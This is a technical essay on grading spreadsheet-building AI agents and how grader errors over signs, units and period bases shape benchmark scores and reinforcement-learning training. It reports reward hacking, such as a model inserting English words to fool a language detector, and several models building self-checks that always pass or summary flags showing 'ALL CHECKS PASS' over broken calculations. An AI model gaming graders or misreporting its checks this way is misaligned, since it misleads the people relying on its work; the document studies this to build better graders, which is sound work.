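The agents that used simple interest instead of the Canadian compound method didn't follow a stated basis of this kind. Poeltl and colleagues don't give the amounts, but on the $2,000,000 loan, the result would depend on how the agents calculated simple interest. If they applied one twelfth of the annual rate each month, they would get a payment of $44,488.90. Half-yearly compounding requires $44,196.91, so the error would be 0.66% and would pass a 1% tolerance. If they charged 12% of the original $2,000,000 every year for five years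 and divided the total by 60, they would get $53,333.33, which is about 21% too high and would fail all three tolerances. The first error is more dangerous because it produces the correct payment for a loan compounded monthly.

An author can't always tell at once whether the wording settles the basis. Lee and colleagues describe a question about the restaurant chain Texas Roadhouse that asks for the "simple average" share of capital expenditure that went to one of its brands over the past five reported quarters as of 9 January 2026. Their system first recorded two readings. The mean of the five quarterly shares is 11.8%. Dividing total spending on the brand over the five quarters by total capital expenditure gives 11.4%, because quarters with more capital expenditure count for more. The agent that wrote the rubric took "simple average" to mean the first and rejected the second.

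The window ends with the third quarter of 2025 because the company had not yet reported the fourth by 9 January. It includes the fourth quarter of 2024, but no filing gives a separate figure for that quarter, so the agent subtracted the first 39 weeks of 2024 from the full year. A grader that compares answers to one decimal distinguishes 11.8% from 11.4%, whereas a 5% tolerance would accept either. But that precision is useful only if the agent interpreted the question correctly, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their automated review doesn't certify that an ambiguous question was read as its author intended.

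## What does training do with wrongly rewarded and wrongly rejected answers?

Training uses grades to change an agent, whereas a benchmark only reports them, so a grading error in training can affect every later workbook. In reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, an agent attempts a task several times and the grader gives each attempt a reward. A training program then adjusts the model to make attempts with higher rewards more likely and the others less likely, and repeats this on new tasks. The program uses only the rewards to judge the attempts, so if the grader accepts a loss reported as a profit, training reinforces that answer as it would a correct one.

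### One group of eight answers

Many training programs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, give its central formula. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage of attempt i with reward rᵢ is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

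A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. The larger the number, the stronger the push.

Suppose a task asks for the company's second-year costs and operating profit in millions, without stating a sign convention. The reference answers are 11.9 and −0.9, and the grader pays 1 if both match and 0 otherwise. The agent makes eight attempts:

- Three give 11.9 and −0.9.
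- Two give −11.9 and −0.9, which is correct in a workbook with negative costs.
- One subtracts revenue from costs and gives 11.9 and 0.9.
- One adds costs to revenue and gives 11.9 and 22.9, and another copies the first year's 9.0 and 3.0.

A strict grader rewards three of the eight. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484, so each rewarded attempt has an advantage of 0.625 ÷ 0.484 = 1.29 and each of the others −0.77. The same calculation for other graders gives:

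| Grader | Three correct, positive costs | Two correct, negative costs | One reversed profit | Two other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict match | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Sound variant list | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Absolute values | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Minus sign removed from the reference only | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

With strict matching, training discourages the two valid alternatives exactly as strongly as the real errors. That would be fair if the task had asked for positive costs, but it didn't, so training penalizes the agent for not guessing the author's preference.

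With absolute values, the reversed profit gets the same +0.58 as the correct answers, so training neither favors reversed profits over correct ones nor corrects them. Suppose the agent later stops making the other errors, and a group contains seven correct answers and one reversed profit. The variant list gives the reversed profit an advantage of −2.65, a strong correction. Absolute values give all eight attempts the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

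The last row shows the parsing bug that strips the minus sign from one side of the comparison. The bug rewards only the attempt that reports the loss as a profit, and because that attempt is the only one rewarded, its advantage is the largest in the table.

### What false rejects cost

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) notes that rule-based graders in mathematics seldom accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. Such graders reject 7 to 14% of correct answers on average, according to the figures Gupta and Joshi quote from the paper.

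*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 226,000 answers that one widely used grader had rejected. Two language models rechecked them and agreed that 38.5% were correct. When people reviewed 200 of these, they found one mistake. The most common causes of the false rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

Xu and colleagues then tracked the same grader during GRPO training, with eight attempts per question. At one early stage, the grader marked all eight attempts wrong for 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. In the 15% of questions that made up the difference, the agent had answered correctly at least once, but every reward was zero, so it learned nothing from them.

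To correct wrong rejections, a small language model re-examined each rejected answer during training. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for a general 7-billion-parameter model, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for a mathematical one. Nearly all of the general model's gain came from a benchmark of answers selected because they were hard to verify, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The training questions were also known to cause false rejections, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of questions.

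An unstated sign convention can leave a group of attempts with no reward in the same way. Suppose an agent solves a task in 60% of its attempts but enters costs as positive numbers in only 10%, independently of whether it solves the task. If the reference has positive costs, a strict grader rewards 6% of attempts, and about 61% of groups of eight (0.94⁸) contain no reward. If the grader accepted both signs, fewer than one group in a thousand would have no reward.

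An agent can often adapt to false rejects if they follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tried a grader that rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, the grader rejected almost every answer. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy rose, though later than usual. An OLMo model learned to fool the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

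By analogy, if every reference answer uses positive costs, a strict grader will probably teach the agent, after a delay, to enter positive costs. That habit may be wrong for the next firm the agent works for. If the sign varies between tasks and nothing in the task reveals it, the agent has no consistent sign to learn and keeps losing rewards for correct work. Reusing the MBABench-2.0 reference workbooks with a strict comparison would cause some of this problem, because the workbooks were not held to the benchmark's own sign convention.

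A designer who can't fix the grader can try to correct the training updates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes two corrections based on the rates of false accepts and false rejects. Gupta and Joshi explain that one of them needs only the false-reject rate, which a small model can estimate by rechecking about a tenth of the rejections. In a test where rejections depended on format, training with this correction scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction. But the correction uses an average rate, so it treats a rejected −11.9 the same as a rejected 22.9.

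### Why convention errors don't average out

Egashira and colleagues call a grading error random if all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. An error is systematic if it depends on the question or on some property of the answer. Errors over conventions are systematic because the grader applies the same rule to every cell. For example, a grader that compares absolute values always accepts a profit with its sign reversed.

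Let f be the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference is

J = 1 − m − f.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training under random errors and finds that the outcome depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, the agent still improves, and the errors mostly just slow it down. If J is zero, the agent stagnates, and if J is negative, it gets worse.

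In the group of eight, comparing absolute values accepts one of the three wrong answers, so f is 1/3. The accepted answer is the profit with its sign reversed. It always earns 1, the same as a correct answer, so further training on the same task creates no difference between them. If the errors were random at the same rate, each kind of wrong answer would earn 1/3 on average while a correct answer earned 1, and training would eventually favor correct answers over reversed profits.

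J can therefore mislead a designer choosing how to handle conventions. Strict matching rejects two of the five correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, so its J is 0.60. Comparing absolute values gives a slightly higher J, 0.67, but leaves losses reported as profits uncorrected. The one-sided parsing bug, however, can be detected from its J of −0.33.

*Rate or Fate?* warns that even when errors are random, false accepts are often worse than false rejects at the same J. In its experiments on writing code, as Gupta and Joshi summarize them, when J was 0.3 a model reached 16.0 if most errors were false rejects and 14.6 if most were false accepts. With an accurate grader, it reached 20.8.

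### Random and systematic errors in the same experiment

Egashira and colleagues compared the two types of error on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with different graders. The table shows the percentage of 500 new questions each model answered correctly, with one answer per question.

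| Grader during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers with a relative error below 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers with a relative error below 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
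| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did limited damage, although the OLMo model lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a common format did almost no damage. Systematically accepting wrong answers was much more harmful.

The near-miss graders are the closest parallel to lenient matching of conventions, because both reward partly right answers. By about step 50, almost every attempt earned a reward. The groups then contained few differences to learn from, and accuracy stalled. Neither rule accepts a reversed sign, which is a relative error of 200%. The 100% rule accepts an answer a thousand times too small, since its error is 99.9%, but Egashira and colleagues don't count how many such answers the models gave.

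Accuracy stalled well below its normal level when the trigger word was "Certainly" and fell almost to zero when it was "python". To explain this, they measure conditional advantage, which is the average advantage an accurate grader would have given to all answers containing the trigger. Answers opening with "Certainly" mostly contained sound reasoning, while the "python" trigger led the model to write code-like text and invent its output. In their tests with three-word phrases, common phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, and common phrases with a negative one produced a collapse.

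For absolute values, the trigger is "the right size, whatever the sign". Six of the eight attempts in the group meet it. An accurate grader would give five of them +0.77 and the reversed profit −1.29, an average of +0.43. If the pattern carries over from phrases to signs, which nobody has tested, absolute values should produce a plateau. The agent would still learn to calculate the amounts but would stop improving at getting their signs right.

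Another result makes a plateau look less certain. When Egashira and colleagues halved the near-miss interval and accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer, the grader falsely accepted fewer answers at the start, but the final results were worse. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models steadily towards answers that were too high or too low. A grader that removes the minus sign only from the reference is also one-sided, because it rewards only positive numbers when the correct answer is a loss.

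They also repeated the near-miss test on a model that had already learned to follow instructions. This model collapsed at every threshold they tried except the smallest, 0.0001, where it plateaued. They think it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to improve it. An agent that can already build a workbook is more like this model than like the untrained ones.

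Some systematic false accepts do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested programming exercises whose unit tests let some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaks raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and that the accepted errors did not become more common over 800 steps. They conclude that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the agent can find the error and repeat it.

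An agent can easily repeat a reversed sign, but doing so saves it little work because it must still get the amount right. A full collapse is therefore unlikely. The agent is more likely to stop checking directions, because checking never increases its reward.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that the average reward can rise while true performance falls, and that even the complete record of rewards does not help detect wrong answers that the grader accepted. Someone therefore has to check a sample of answers independently. In the arithmetic experiments, using an accurate grader at every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step.

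### What spreadsheet training runs reward

In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on tasks from an Excel forum. The full training set has 5,928 tasks, each with a starting workbook and a finished one. After 60 training steps, the model solved 23.4% of the 912 tasks in SpreadsheetBench, up from 19.3%.

The reward is 1 if every cell in the answer region matches the reference workbook and 0 otherwise. The grader recalculates the workbook in Excel, rounds numbers to two decimals and requires an exact match. It also accepts numbers stored as text and treats an empty string as an empty cell. Under the published rules, it doesn't take absolute values or try other scales, so −11.9 doesn't match 11.9, and −900 doesn't match −0.9.

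Rounding hides some differences between small fractions. A fall of 0.4%, stored as −0.004, and a rise of 0.4% both round to zero, so the grader accepts a reversed sign. It also can't distinguish the two readings of the 12% loan by their monthly rates, because 0.01 and 0.009489 both round to 0.01. The author of a task about growth or interest rates could avoid this by asking for percentages instead of fractions, or by rounding less.

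Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *SheetAlign*, give partial credit instead. They count the cells that the agent should have changed, the cells it did change and the cells it changed correctly. From these they calculate an F1 score, which falls if the agent misses a required change or makes an unnecessary one. The correctness part of the reward is

0.75 × F1 + 0.25 × H,

where H is 1 if the whole task is correct and 0 otherwise. Smaller terms for running without errors and for output quality come on top.

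One experiment compared several training setups on the same base model. The model trained with a reward based only on the final outcome solved 29.1% of SpreadsheetBench and 22.3% of a second benchmark with many finance tasks. The model trained first on a broader reward and then on partial credit solved 30.0% and 25.3%. Partial credit can't account for the whole improvement, because the second model also had an extra stage of training.

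Neither team trained a second agent with a different rule for signs or scales. Gupta and Joshi, who searched the literature up to September 2026, say that training studies of grader errors in agent tasks do not yet exist. Any claim about how comparing absolute values or rescaling answers would affect a trained spreadsheet agent is therefore an inference from results on mathematics, programming and arithmetic tasks.

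Chi and colleagues report that during training, the average number of turns per task fell from about 20 to 11 and the model's responses became shorter. Under their strict reward, the agent still benefited from a check that caught a wrong sign. If a reward ignored signs, that check would be an obvious step to drop.

### Will later cells expose the error?

Comparing absolute values can still be defended, because a workbook has many connected cells. A wrong sign in one cell changes the size of the values in cells that depend on it, so a reward that covers many cells will penalize the error anyway. This is true of a reversed item inside a sum, such as the payroll tax booked as an inflow.

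It is less true of a reversed formula. Modellers usually write a formula once and copy it across the row, so an agent that computes costs minus revenue will probably do so in both years. Its profits are then −3.0 and 0.9 instead of 3.0 and −0.9. Errors that reverse everything together keep every size intact:

| Later figure | Correct | With reversed profits | Do absolute values expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
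| Profit over two years | 2.1 | −2.1 | No |
| Profit margin, year 2 | −8.2% | 8.2% | No |
| Closing cash, if $5.0 million at the start and profit is the only cash flow | 7.1 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Tax at 25%, charged only on profits, year 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Yes |

A sign error shows up only where a formula combines the reversed figure with one that isn't reversed, such as opening cash, or treats profits and losses differently. Similarly, if every amount is a thousand times too large, a grader that tries scale factors accepts them all.

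The reply therefore holds if the answer cells include a figure that shows the reversal and the reward gives that figure enough weight. It fails for a short task that asks only for profits, growth rates and margins.

Catching sign errors in only some tasks may still help. Egashira and colleagues repeated their tests with graders that accepted the trigger only some of the time. When "python" earned a false accept in 80% of cases, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting it. The plateaus also became milder as the rate fell. If half of the tasks contained a closing cash balance, grading on absolute values might also do less harm. But those graders accepted the trigger at random, whereas an agent could learn that signs matter only in tasks with a cash balance.

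The type of reward also affects how soon the correction comes. Suppose a task has ten answer cells and a reversed profit row spoils only the closing cash. Chi and colleagues' rule of requiring every cell to match would pay the attempt nothing. Wang and colleagues' formula gives it 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. If one of eight attempts is fully correct, one has reversed profits and six get only four cells right, the advantages are:

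| Reward | Fully correct | Reversed profits | Four cells right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells must match | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Partial credit | +2.29 | +0.98 | −0.55 |

Early in training, partial credit makes the attempt with reversed profits more likely, because most other attempts are worse. Training still reinforces the fully correct attempt more strongly. Once the other seven attempts are all correct, the attempt with reversed profits has an advantage of −2.65 under either reward. If closing cash were not one of the answer cells, its advantage would be zero under both.

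## How can a grader check the convention explicitly?

A grader can first establish which convention the agent used, convert the whole workbook under it, and then test the magnitude, sign, scale and period basis of each answer separately. A grader that compares numbers without that first step will reward a loss reported as a profit if it ignores signs, and will reject correct work in other conventions if it accepts only one.

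Separate tests also show why an answer failed. If a third of rejections are sign errors on costs, the author knows to check the task's wording before blaming the agents' arithmetic.

### The procedure

If the task prescribes a convention, the grader takes it from there. Otherwise the author can add a declaration block, a few cells in which the agent states its convention by choosing from fixed lists. For the company and the loan, the two correct workbooks would contain:

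| Field | Workbook A | Workbook B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored unit of the profit statement | $ million | $ thousand |
| Costs entered as | Positive | Negative |
| Growth rates stored as | Fraction | Percentage number |
| Loan instalment entered as | Positive | Negative |

The block has no field for the sign of profit, because no recognized convention makes a loss positive in a row labelled "operating profit". It also has no field for the loan's period basis, because the task specifies that basis. If the task left it open, the agent would declare a basis for each loan, and the grader would recalculate the reference using that basis.

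The grader then works through these steps:

1. Check that every field contains one of the allowed choices.
2. Convert all the answers to the reference's convention, using one set of factors for the whole workbook.
3. Compare each converted answer with its reference, keeping the sign and allowing only for rounding.
4. Test each mismatch again with the opposite sign, with a power of ten, with both, and under other period bases. Record which of these explains it, or "magnitude" if none does. The answer stays wrong whatever the explanation.
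5. Check that headings, row labels and number formats agree with the declaration.
6. Calculate accounting identities, such as revenue less costs equals profit, from the workbook's own cells.
7. Combine the results into a reward.

In Workbook B, for example, the costs become −11,900 ÷ −1,000 = 11.9 and the profit becomes −900 ÷ 1,000 = −0.9, as in Workbook A. Step 4 can't classify an error when the reference is zero, because zero has no sign and stays zero at any scale.

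The label check must account for number formats. A cell that stores −900,000 and displays (0.9) under a "$ million" heading is consistent if the agent declared dollars as the stored unit, because the format divides the displayed value by a million. A growth rate stored as −8.33 in a cell with a percent format is inconsistent.

The table shows the outcome for the two correct workbooks, the three wrong profits and two other errors. Every case except Workbook B uses Workbook A's conventions unless the table says otherwise.

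| Workbook | Values after conversion | Labels | Revenue less costs equals profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workbook A | All match | Agree | Yes |
| Workbook B | All match | Agree | Yes |
| Year 2 profit of 0.9 | Sign error | Agree | No |
| Year 2 profit of 22.9 | Magnitude error | Agree | No |
| Year 2 profit of −900 under "$ million" | Scale error | Agree | No |
| All amounts in thousands under "$ million" headings, declared as thousands | All match | Disagree | Yes |
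| Instalment of $43,871.39, from reading 12% as an effective rate | Period error | Agree | Yes |

Only the label check catches a workbook that overstates every value a thousandfold. Finding the labels is the hardest part to automate, since the unit may be beside the row, above the block or in the sheet's header. To explain why they use a language model for most of their criteria, Poeltl and colleagues give the example of units placed one to three cells from their numbers. A designer can have a language model locate the label and a program check it against the stored value.

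### Can an agent declare its way out of an error?

Declared units can hide a scale error if the agent may choose a different unit for each row. Suppose an agent works in millions but enters −900 for the second year's profit, which should be −0.9. If it declares thousands for that row, the grader will convert −900 to −0.9 and accept it. The declaration should therefore cover the whole profit statement. The revenue of 11.0, which is in millions, would then fail if the agent declared thousands.

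The declaration must also agree with the labels that human readers see. If the agent also changes the row's label to "$ thousand", anyone who reads the label will interpret −900 correctly. The workbook now mixes units, which is poor practice, but a designer can allow labelled exceptions like this without accepting the original error.

Using fixed choices instead of a free-text field prevents an agent from writing "losses shown as positive numbers" to make its reversed profit match, or writing something vague enough to fit either sign. The list should contain only complete conventions that the author recognizes, including "positive on calculation sheets, negative on presentation sheets" for workbooks that follow the FAST standard.

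Requiring a declaration is also stricter than accepting a workbook that fits any recognized convention. For the company and the loan, it reduces the number of accepted sets of answers from 24 to one.

Requiring a declaration adds a new way to fail. An agent may build Workbook B correctly but declare its costs as positive, and the grader will then reject sound calculations because of one wrong entry. If the block exists only for the grader, that is arguably a false reject. The rejection is easier to defend if the block is part of the workbook's documentation, because a colleague who relied on it would misread the costs. Poeltl and colleagues already ask for something similar, a glossary of the workbook's conventions. The grader should still count these failures separately, so that the author can see how many workbooks fail on the declaration alone.

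### What accounting identities catch and miss

An accounting identity is an equation that holds in any correct set of accounts. On a balance sheet, assets equal liabilities plus equity, the owners' share of the business. Opening cash plus the period's net cash flow equals closing cash, which must also equal the cash on the balance sheet. A grader can check these identities without a reference answer, so it can apply them to every period of a model, including cells that no question covers.

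The payroll tax shows what they can detect. Suppose the company that pays it starts the month with $5.0 million in cash, equity of the same amount and nothing else. Its correct net cash flow and profit for the month are both $0.7 million, and either rises to $1.3 million if the agent treats the $0.3 million tax as money received. Amounts are in millions:

| Tax treated as money received in | Closing cash | Closing equity | Does the balance sheet balance? |
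|---|---|---|---|
| Neither statement (correct) | 5.7 | 5.7 | Yes |
| The cash flow statement only | 6.3 | 5.7 | No, by 0.6 |
| The cash flow and profit statements | 6.3 | 6.3 | Yes |

An agent that makes the same mistake in both statements passes. A zero-balance check on the loan has the same weakness. If an agent treats 12% as an effective annual rate when calculating the instalment but charges 1% a month on the balance, about $50,400 is still outstanding after the last payment, and the agent fails the check. If it treats 12% as an effective rate in both calculations, the balance reaches zero and the agent passes, although every instalment is wrong.

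Errors of scale are even harder to detect with an accounting identity. Assets still equal liabilities plus equity when every figure is multiplied by 1,000 or by −1. The grader therefore also needs to check a figure it knows from the task. For the company above, opening cash must be 5.0 after conversion. Poeltl and colleagues have a criterion of this kind, "Starting values", which requires the agent to carry over the given inputs with the correct unit and scale.

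The grader should calculate the identities itself instead of trusting the agent's own checks. A training reward based on the agent's summary flags would reward it for writing "OK", even when the checks behind them were broken or meaningless. On one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those five values, which an average always does. Grok 4.6 built a summary flag that counted cells containing "FAIL", so it showed "OK" even when a check returned an error value. Poeltl and colleagues found flags that hid broken checks in dozens of workbooks. In one by Claude Opus 5, the summary read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculations contained errors.

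A grader can also change an input and recalculate. If the second year's costs fall from 11.9 to 10.0, profit should rise from −0.9 to 1.0. A formula that produced −0.9 by putting a minus sign in front of an absolute value would now give −1.0. The judge in MBABench-2.0 assesses robustness to changed inputs by reasoning about the formulas, without recalculating them.

### Should one failed test cost the whole reward?

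A gate pays nothing if any test fails, while partial credit deducts something for each failure. A designer can also combine them by paying for the share of matching answers, but only if the declaration, labels and identities pass. For the eight figures compared in Workbooks A and B, the rewards would be:

| Workbook | Gate on every test | Share of matching answers | Share, if declaration, labels and identities pass |
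|---|---|---|---|
| Workbook A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Revenue growth of 8.33% instead of −8.33% | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Year 2 profit of 0.9 | 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| All amounts in thousands under "$ million" headings, declared as thousands | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the combined rule, growth with the wrong sign loses one eighth of the reward, the same as any other wrong growth rate. The penalties are deliberately equal. If a sign error lost more of the reward than an unrelated wrong number, an agent unsure of the direction would do better to enter a number at random.

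Rogo, which makes AI software for finance, says its Big Finance Bench gives partial credit by step. An agent earns credit for the right definition of annual recurring revenue even if it picks the wrong period, and it loses credit at the step where it failed. Rogo also reports final-answer accuracy separately, so a well-reasoned answer for the wrong year isn't counted as correct. In training, partial credit distinguishes between attempts that a gate would score as equal failures.

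Its weakness is that a convention can count for very little. Poeltl and colleagues calculate a weighted Score from all their criteria, and an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%. By their formula, if all criteria apply, a consistent sign convention is worth about 2.4% of the Score, while a single labelled date that drives the timeline is worth 2.9%. An agent trained on the Score that could do only one of these could therefore gain more by adding the date than by fixing its signs. The small weight matters less when attempts are otherwise equal, because GRPO measures each reward relative to the spread of rewards in its group.

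When a language model runs the tests, a gate can reject sound workbooks because the model's mistakes accumulate across criteria. With the 1.82% false-alarm rate of the judge in MBABench-2.0, only about 13.5% of perfect workbooks would pass a gate on all 109 judged criteria (0.9818¹⁰⁹). The benchmark's pass rule tolerates a few violations, which raises the figure to 94.6%. A gate on just three judged criteria would still reject about 5% of sound workbooks. Tests that a program can run, such as comparing values and checking the identities, don't add such errors, so they are better candidates for a gate.

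### Sign and unit criteria in the two MBABench versions

Both versions of MBABench score conventions separately from final answers. The first, by Yen and colleagues, bases half of the total score on accuracy and 15% of that half on sign consistency, which is 7.5% of the total. MBABench-2.0, by Poeltl and colleagues, covers conventions in several criteria. The weights below follow from its formula when all 129 criteria apply.

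| Criterion | What it requires | Importance | Share of the Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final calculation accuracy | Every answer is correct | Ultra important | 10.4% |
| Starting values | Inputs keep their value, unit and scale | Highly important | 4.3% |
| Consistent sign convention | One convention holds across the model | Ultra important | 2.4% |
| Consistent units | Scales are not mixed, and exceptions have labels | Highly important | 1.1% |
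| Units carried through correctly | Units don't change between the assumptions and the outputs | Important | 0.4% |

The sign criterion has the highest importance rating but a smaller share of the Score than the starting values, because Poeltl and colleagues divide the Score first among categories and then among the criteria in each. Accuracy gets 19%, split among three criteria, while the category that contains the sign convention gets 8%, split among nine.

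The criterion covers cases that comparing answers would miss. A cost entered as positive on one sheet and negative on another violates it, even if both lead to the right profit. Taken literally, the criterion would also fail a workbook that follows the FAST standard, so a designer who lets agents choose their convention would have to relax it.

Separate criteria for period basis require a model to follow the company's real fiscal year and to calculate partial periods with a day-count convention that suits the task and jurisdiction. Both criteria are ultra important, but they apply only to tasks whose models need them.

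### Predicting the scale separately

*TAT-QA* (2021) had already separated numbers from their scales. It introduced questions about the tables and text of financial reports, along with a model that produced a number or text and used a separate classifier to choose its scale from none, thousand, million, billion and percent. A program then combined the two and compared the result with the reference. If the answer was $11.9 million, the number 11.9 with the scale "thousand" was wrong, but the researchers could see which part had failed.

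*Answering Numerical Reasoning Questions in Table-Text Hybrid Contents* (2022) used this separation to measure how much scale errors lowered accuracy. Giving its model the correct scale, instead of having the model predict it, raised accuracy only slightly, to 84.2%, so most of the remaining errors had other causes. The designer of a workbook grader can run the same experiment by substituting the correct unit or sign, rerunning the comparison without changing the reward, and counting how many more workbooks would pass. The 2022 result is weak evidence about today's agents, which build whole workbooks and are far more capable.

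### What company filings show about declared conventions

The largest working example of declared conventions is XBRL, the format U.S. public companies use to tag the figures in their financial reports so that programs can read them. The definition of a monetary item can give it a debit or credit balance, which determines what a positive number means. Costs have a debit balance, so a company with costs of $11.9 million tags them as positive, even if the printed statement shows them in parentheses.

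In Inline XBRL, the version embedded in a readable web page, a scale attribute gives the power of ten that multiplies the displayed number, and a sign attribute marks a value as negative. A displayed 11.9 with a scale of 6 becomes 11,900,000. The second year's loss, displayed as (0.9), needs a scale of 6 and a minus in the sign attribute. Every figure also carries its date or period.

A company can still choose how to display a value. insightsoftware's *4 Most Common XBRL Errors*, a page from a reporting software maker, explains that a negated label displays a value with the opposite sign. Companies usually show exercised, cancelled and expired stock options as negative numbers because they reduce a total. But the number of options exercised can't be negative, so the stored value should be positive and the negated label should add the minus sign.

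Filers nevertheless often got signs wrong. A 2010 report by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *Staff Observations From Review of Interactive Data Financial Statements*, had a section on negative values, and the SEC's *Staff Observations from the Review of Interactive Data Financial Statements* (2011) reported that the same issues continued. According to Posner, in *Staff Technical Observations on Review of XBRL Financial Statements*, staff found that wrongly entered negative values were the most common error. Compliance Week attributed some of the errors to preparers who were used to paper and added minus signs to numbers already negative by definition.

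*Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors*, a blog post that relays figures from the data company Calcbench, reports sign errors in about 50% of filings and scale errors in 8 to 12%. The post doesn't describe the method behind these figures. A filing contains many numbers, and a single wrong sign may be enough to count it, so the figures don't measure the share of individual numbers that were wrong.

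Scale errors have persisted. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a company whose public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, was $800 million on the web page and $8 billion in the XBRL data. That is a factor of ten, which corresponds to no unit in common use. XBRL US (2025), the standard's U.S. organization, passed on a newer SEC staff finding in which $78 million had become $78. Leaving out the scale attribute would produce this error. Staff also found period errors, in which companies gave the float as of the end of the second fiscal quarter but tagged it with the end of the fiscal year.

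A declaration block in a workbook is open to the same mistakes, since it adds a place where the agent can enter the wrong unit or sign. The SEC addresses these mistakes by requiring the tagged data to match the readable report, and the label check applies the same rule to a workbook. XBRL also has a counterpart to accounting identities. A filing describes which items add up to which totals, with a weight of 1 or −1 for each item. The SEC has written to companies about the requirement to include these relationships, and its *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* lists the sample letter from 2014.

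### How reliably do language models judge signs and units?

A program can test the values and identities, but both MBABench versions leave the sign convention to a language-model judge. There is little published evidence on how well such judges check it.

Yen and colleagues tested their judge, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, by inserting errors into correct workbooks. One error was a wrong sign, and the judge caught it. They also had experts check its verdicts on 24 workbooks built by agents. The judge was right in 92% of 408 verdicts across all criteria, and it agreed with the experts on the sign criterion in all 24 workbooks. Twenty-four agreements are compatible with an error rate of almost 12% (at 95% confidence). If most of those workbooks contained no sign error, the agreements are also weak evidence that the judge can find one.

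Poeltl and colleagues ran a larger test of their judge, which uses GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of the 109 judged criteria, they prepared one workbook that clearly satisfied it and one with an unambiguous violation that was not easy to spot. The judge assessed each workbook three times, and 98.2% of its 654 verdicts were correct. It raised 1 false alarm in 327 verdicts on clean workbooks and missed 11 violations in 327 verdicts on faulty ones.

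Poeltl and colleagues don't report the sign and unit criteria separately, only that no category fell below 93%. The judge was right in at least two of three runs on 217 of the 218 workbooks, so it very probably caught the sign violation. But the evidence is again a single workbook with a single error. They also adjusted the judge's setup after early runs of this validation, so its accuracy on new examples may be lower.

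The judge did worse on real workbooks, missing 11.1% of violations in the experts' check of agents' attempts, compared with 3.4% in the controlled test. The experts' check covered 12 attempts with one verdict each on the sign convention, so at most 12 of its 1,152 verdicts concern that convention. Since agents in this benchmark mostly keep to one sign convention and one unit scale, few of those 12 can have tested whether the judge detects a violation.

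Such misses do less harm in training if they are random than if they are systematic. When Poeltl and colleagues had the judge grade 90 attempts three times each, it gave the same verdict all three times for 90.0% of attempt-criterion pairs. If its mistakes were independent from run to run, the figure would be 89.7%. A judge that always missed the same violations would repeat its verdicts more often, so many of the mistakes appear to be random. But the figure is an average over all criteria, and an agent in training could still find one kind of sign error that the judge regularly misses.

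### A test set for the grader

A designer can measure a grader's accuracy on conventions directly by testing it on workbooks whose correct verdicts are known. For each task, a program can take a correct workbook and create versions that use other valid conventions, as well as versions that contain errors. The grader must pass all of the former and fail all of the latter. When the program changes a convention, it must change the formulas as well as the values, and it must recalculate the file before grading.

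For the company and the loan, these valid versions belong in the set:

| Must pass | Fault in the grader that it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Workbooks A and B | Recognizes only one convention |
| Costs positive in the calculations and negative in the presentation, with labels | Requires one sign on every sheet |
| Amounts stored in dollars and displayed in millions | Confuses the number format with the stored value |
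| Loss typed as text in parentheses | Loses the sign when reading the number |
| Loan rate stated as 1% a month instead of a nominal 12% a year | Rejects an equivalent period basis |

Each faulty version should contain one error and name the test that ought to catch it:

| Must fail | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Year 2 profit of 0.9 | Sign error |
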